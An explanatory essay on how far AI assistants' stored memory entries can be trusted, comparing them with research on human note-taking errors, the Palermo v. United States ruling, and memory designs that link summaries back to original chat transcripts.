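People have long relied on notes of what others said, and researchers have checked some of these notes against recordings.

The most junior doctor often writes the notes of a hospital ward round. For *Lost in transcription* (2025), Treloar, Ting and colleagues filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals and compared the discussion with the patients' records. They identified 1,230 major points, defined as those whose omission from the notes could seriously affect the patient's progress or delay discharge.

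| Major points | Share |
|---|---|
| Recorded correctly | 67.6% |
| Left out | 28.3% |
| Recorded incorrectly | 4.1% |

When a major point appeared in the notes, it was right about 94 percent of the time. A point's absence was much weaker evidence that nobody had discussed it. If the notes omit 28 percent of the major points discussed, a point is at most about 3.5 times as likely to be missing when nobody discussed it as when somebody did. Memory entries omit far more by design. If an assistant stored half of the conditions its users mentioned, a condition would be only twice as likely to be missing when the user never mentioned it as when she did. Her fairly confident recollection of mentioning it could outweigh that.

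Some mistakes in the ward notes reversed what the patient had said. One patient said "I still feel nauseous", but the note read "Denies nausea or vomiting". Exact details can be wrong too, as when a referral planned for Monday was recorded as planned for Wednesday. Accuracy ranged from 35.5 to 88.9 percent across interns, and those with more experience did no better. Memory software also varies, so an error rate for Mem0 is little guide to how far to trust ChatGPT's memory.

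Notes can also misrepresent what prompted a remark. In *Accuracy of Investigators' Verbatim Notes of Their Forensic Interviews*, Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2000) checked supposedly verbatim notes of 20 interviews with children in Israel against recordings. The notes linked only 44 percent of the children's details to the right type of question, and the errors tended to make the questioning look more open than it was. For example, a child's reply to "Was he wearing a hat?" could look like part of her answer to "What happened?"

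A memory entry usually omits the assistant's side of the exchange. If an assistant asks "Have you thought about leaving nursing?" and the user types "maybe", the entry "User is thinking about leaving nursing" makes the idea look like hers, though she may well remember that the assistant raised it.

A speaker's approval is a limited safeguard against errors in a written record. In many countries, a police officer interviews a witness, writes a statement in the first person, and has the witness sign it. In *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence*, Milne, Nunan and colleagues (2022) compared 15 such statements from two British police forces with transcripts of the interviews. The witnesses had signed all of them as accurate, but every one contained errors, and 13 included details that the witness hadn't mentioned.

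| In the interview | In the signed statement |
|---|---|
| "Few of the lads" | "Gang of youths" |
| "One of them", carrying a TV | "They were carrying TV" |
| "Couldn't hear what was being said" | "I recall the conversation during this" |
| "I didn't actually see any damage" | Omitted |

Between 19 and 87 percent of details matched the interview. The sample is small and mostly covers thefts, and the researchers counted every detail, however minor. But dropping the limits on what the witness saw and heard is the same kind of change as turning "might" into "has decided". Milne and colleagues also cite research in which witnesses failed to notice revisions to their own statements. They warn that a witness who rereads a faulty statement before a trial may come to remember the faulty version.

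These comparisons with human note-takers are limited because people have to keep up with speech. In *A controlled analysis of professionals' contemporaneous notes of interviews* (Cauchi, Powell and Hughes-Scholes, 2010), 107 experienced investigators took notes while someone read interviews aloud for 15 minutes at about 2.2 words a second. They wrote down 61 percent of the details about the alleged abuse. A language model has the whole text available, so its omissions have other causes, and we can't use human rates to predict them.

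### Palermo v. United States

American law treats a summary of what someone said differently from the person's own statement. The Supreme Court's *Palermo v. United States* (1959) concerned a man convicted of evading income tax. His accountant, an important witness, testified that the accounting firm had not received a handwritten record of the man's dividends until early 1953, after the tax investigation had begun. Before the trial, the accountant had spent three and a half hours with government agents, one of whom then wrote a memorandum of about 600 words. The defense wanted to use the memorandum to challenge the accountant's testimony.

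A federal law, the Jencks Act, required prosecutors to hand over a witness's earlier statements for this purpose. It recognized two kinds:

- a written statement that the witness had made and had signed or otherwise approved
- a substantially verbatim record of what the witness said, made at the time

The memorandum was neither, so the defense could not obtain it. The Court wrote that "Distortion can be a product of selectivity", and that a report can mislead even if each part it selects is accurate. It also noted that Congress had thought it grossly unfair to challenge a witness with words that were really the investigator's.

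Most memory entries would fail both tests. A model selects and rewords the remark, usually without the user's approval. If an assistant tells the nurse "You said in January that you had decided to leave", it presents the software's summary as her statement. "According to my note from January, you had decided to leave" would be more accurate and easier for her to dispute.

An entry that the user dictated or corrected herself is closer to a signed statement. In a 1961 case, the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that a statement the witness has signed or approved counts as the witness's own even if nobody wrote it down at the time. But the signed statements that Milne and colleagues examined give reason not to treat approval as proof of accuracy, and clicking past a notification is a weaker form of approval than signing.

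The decision is a limited guide because it interprets a law about which documents prosecutors must hand over and contains no evidence about how accurate summaries are. In addition, four of the nine justices agreed only with the result. Writing for them, Justice William Brennan imagined a witness who tells an agent for several hours that he knows nothing of a crime and then describes it in detail at the trial. A short summary recording his denial would be very useful to the defense, even though far from verbatim.

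Brennan's example shows when a bare summary deserves weight. A selective note-taker can easily drop a "might", but is much less likely to turn a detailed account into a denial. Likewise, if the January entry read "User loves nursing and isn't considering other work", and the nurse now remembered that she had already decided to resign, a lost hedge couldn't explain the difference. The software would have had to misread her completely or confuse her with someone else.

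### When users revise their past

People can also misremember their earlier views to fit their present ones. Suppose the nurse's shifts improve, she stays, and in September she is sure she never seriously meant to leave. Many people who had decided to leave and then stayed might remember it the same way.

Suppose 60 percent of users who had decided to leave nursing would later remember only considering it, as would 90 percent of those who had only considered it. The user's memory then favors "considering" by just 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that the stored entry is a dated, close paraphrase: "On 12 January, user wrote that she had decided to leave nursing in the spring." If the software writes this for 95 percent of users who have decided and only 10 percent of those who are considering, the entry favors "decided" by 9.5 to 1. Starting from even odds, the probability that she had decided is about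 86 percent, so the entry deserves more weight than her memory.

A user's memory of her past intentions is more convincing when it doesn't fit her present situation. A nurse who has resigned but remembers being undecided in January is more convincing than one who has stayed and remembers never meaning to leave. Hindsight would have pushed the first nurse to remember that she already meant to leave, while the second could be revising her past without realizing it.

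The accountant in the Palermo case shows why dates are useful. In July 1956 he couldn't recall when his firm had received the dividend record. In August he swore in an affidavit that he now remembered, and at the trial he testified to the later date. He may have recovered a real memory after further thought, or he may have reconstructed one. We can't tell which from the two dated documents, but without the July transcript nobody could have known that his recollection had changed.

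### What raises or lowers an entry's weight

These conditions apply when the dispute is about the past and no transcript is available:

| | Entry deserves less weight | Entry deserves more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Type of detail | A plan, mood or degree of certainty | A name, figure or date that the user typed |
| Wording | A firm statement with no qualifier | A quotation, or a paraphrase that keeps its qualifiers |
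| Origin | The model inferred it, or the assistant suggested it | The user stated it without prompting |
| Date | Missing, or worked out by the software | The date of the chat is attached |
| Approval | The user never saw the entry | The user dictated or corrected it at the time |
| Later edits | A model has rewritten it or merged it with others | Nobody has changed it since the chat |
| Support | Several entries come from one remark | The user said it in separate chats |
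| The user's recollection | She gave it before reading the entry, or it goes against her present view | It conveniently matches her present view |

Users can see an entry's wording, but most products don't show whether a model inferred the entry or how many remarks it is based on. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's saved memories can have a version history on some plans, which lets users see whether an entry has changed since ChatGPT wrote it. This is useful because, in the 2024 test by Wu and colleagues, ChatGPT often recorded a fact correctly and altered it later.

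The conditions don't all count equally. A missing date matters little for the entry "User is vegetarian" in a dispute about what the user meant, but it makes "User is looking for a new job" hard to interpret. An inferred entry can be more useful than a quotation if the inference is right, so it makes sense to keep inferences and label them as inferences.

### Why the transcript should settle disputes over wording

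The transcript of a typed chat contains the remark itself, so we don't have to estimate a note-taker's accuracy. If the transcript contains "might", the nurse wrote "might", even if her memory or the stored entry clearly differs. Weighing the entry against her memory makes sense only when the transcript is missing or nobody can find the message.

The stored record deserves less weight in a few cases. When a user speaks to an assistant, software has to turn the speech into text, and OpenAI warns that its transcripts of uploaded audio may contain errors. Someone else may have used the account. A failed search also doesn't prove that the user never wrote a remark, because she may have deleted the chat or the search may have missed it.

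The assistant should also show the messages around the remark, including its own. The nurse's "maybe" means little without the question that prompted it, and a single sentence can mislead in the same way as the selective summaries the Supreme Court described.

Even when the transcript shows exactly what the user wrote, her account of what she meant still counts. Siegel and colleagues found that readers who can see the exact words tend to take them too literally. The nurse may have made a firm decision but written "might" out of caution, and the transcript can't rule that out.

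### Designs that return the original text

An assistant can use condensed notes to find a conversation and then show the conversation instead of the notes. Lewis (2026), in *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory*, tested this on 14,340 exchanges between one software developer and the coding assistant Claude Code. For each exchange, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote one or two sentences about what happened and added one distinguishing detail, reusing the developer's own terms where it could. The notes averaged 38 tokens, compared with 371 for the original exchanges. Each note records which conversation and turns it came from, so the software can search the notes but always show the developer the original text.

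Lewis measured how well search returned the right conversation for 201 test queries. Each query scored 1 if the first fully relevant result ranked first, one half if it ranked second, one third if it ranked third, and so on.

| Text searched | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original text | 0.745 |
| Notes | 0.717 |
| Both | 0.759 |

Searching the notes instead of the original text therefore made results only slightly worse in this test, and it also found some things that searching the original text missed. The best search of the original text put a fully relevant result first for 122 queries and the best search of the notes did so for 119, but only 77 queries were in both groups.

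Searching by meaning worked about as well on the notes as on the originals, but searching by keyword was clearly worse on the notes because they kept only 27 percent of an exchange's most distinctive words. A user who remembers an odd phrase from an old chat is therefore more likely to find it by searching the transcript.

The results come from one person's programming work. Five small language models judged which search results were relevant, and they agreed only slightly more than chance. Lewis also didn't test how well an assistant would work from the notes alone, although the proposed design has it do so most of the time and look up the original when it needs a detail. Under that design, the developer would see accurate text whenever he searched, but a distorted note could still affect the assistant's other answers.

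Kfir and Kfir go further and treat the original text as the "memory of record". Their system would also save the model's internal state after it reads each conversation, so that the model could answer questions without processing the text again. If that saved state became unusable, the model would go back to the text. For each question, the model would read the stored conversations one by one, quote relevant passages with their dates, and decline to answer from a conversation that doesn't support an answer. It would also report how many conversations it had read and how many were unavailable. That count matters in a dispute because failing to find a remark is much stronger evidence if the model has checked every conversation.

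They haven't yet tested how accurate the system's answers would be. But they estimate that a heavy user who exchanges 30,000 tokens a day with an assistant would produce about 49 megabytes of text in a year. The saved states would need thousands of times as much space. Storage is therefore a reason to keep only some saved states, but hardly a reason to discard transcripts.

ChatGPT and Claude already link some answers to the past chats behind them. Gemini lists "Previous chats" among its sources if it used them, but Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label sometimes appears by mistake. These links appear only with answers, so a user who doubts an entry on the memory page has to ask about it in a chat and hope the search finds the right conversation.

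Linking each entry to the message behind it would be more direct, and Lewis's notes show that this takes only a few identifiers. One sentence in a memory summary might need links to several chats. The links would stop working if the user deleted those chats, which she may have good reason to do. The assistant could then mark the entry as no longer checkable, or ask her whether to keep it.

Some features delete the source material on purpose. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a plugin that takes notes in meetings and saves a summary with action items. The plugin deletes the audio as soon as the notes are ready, so a participant who remembers agreeing to a task "only if the budget allows" can't replay the meeting to check.
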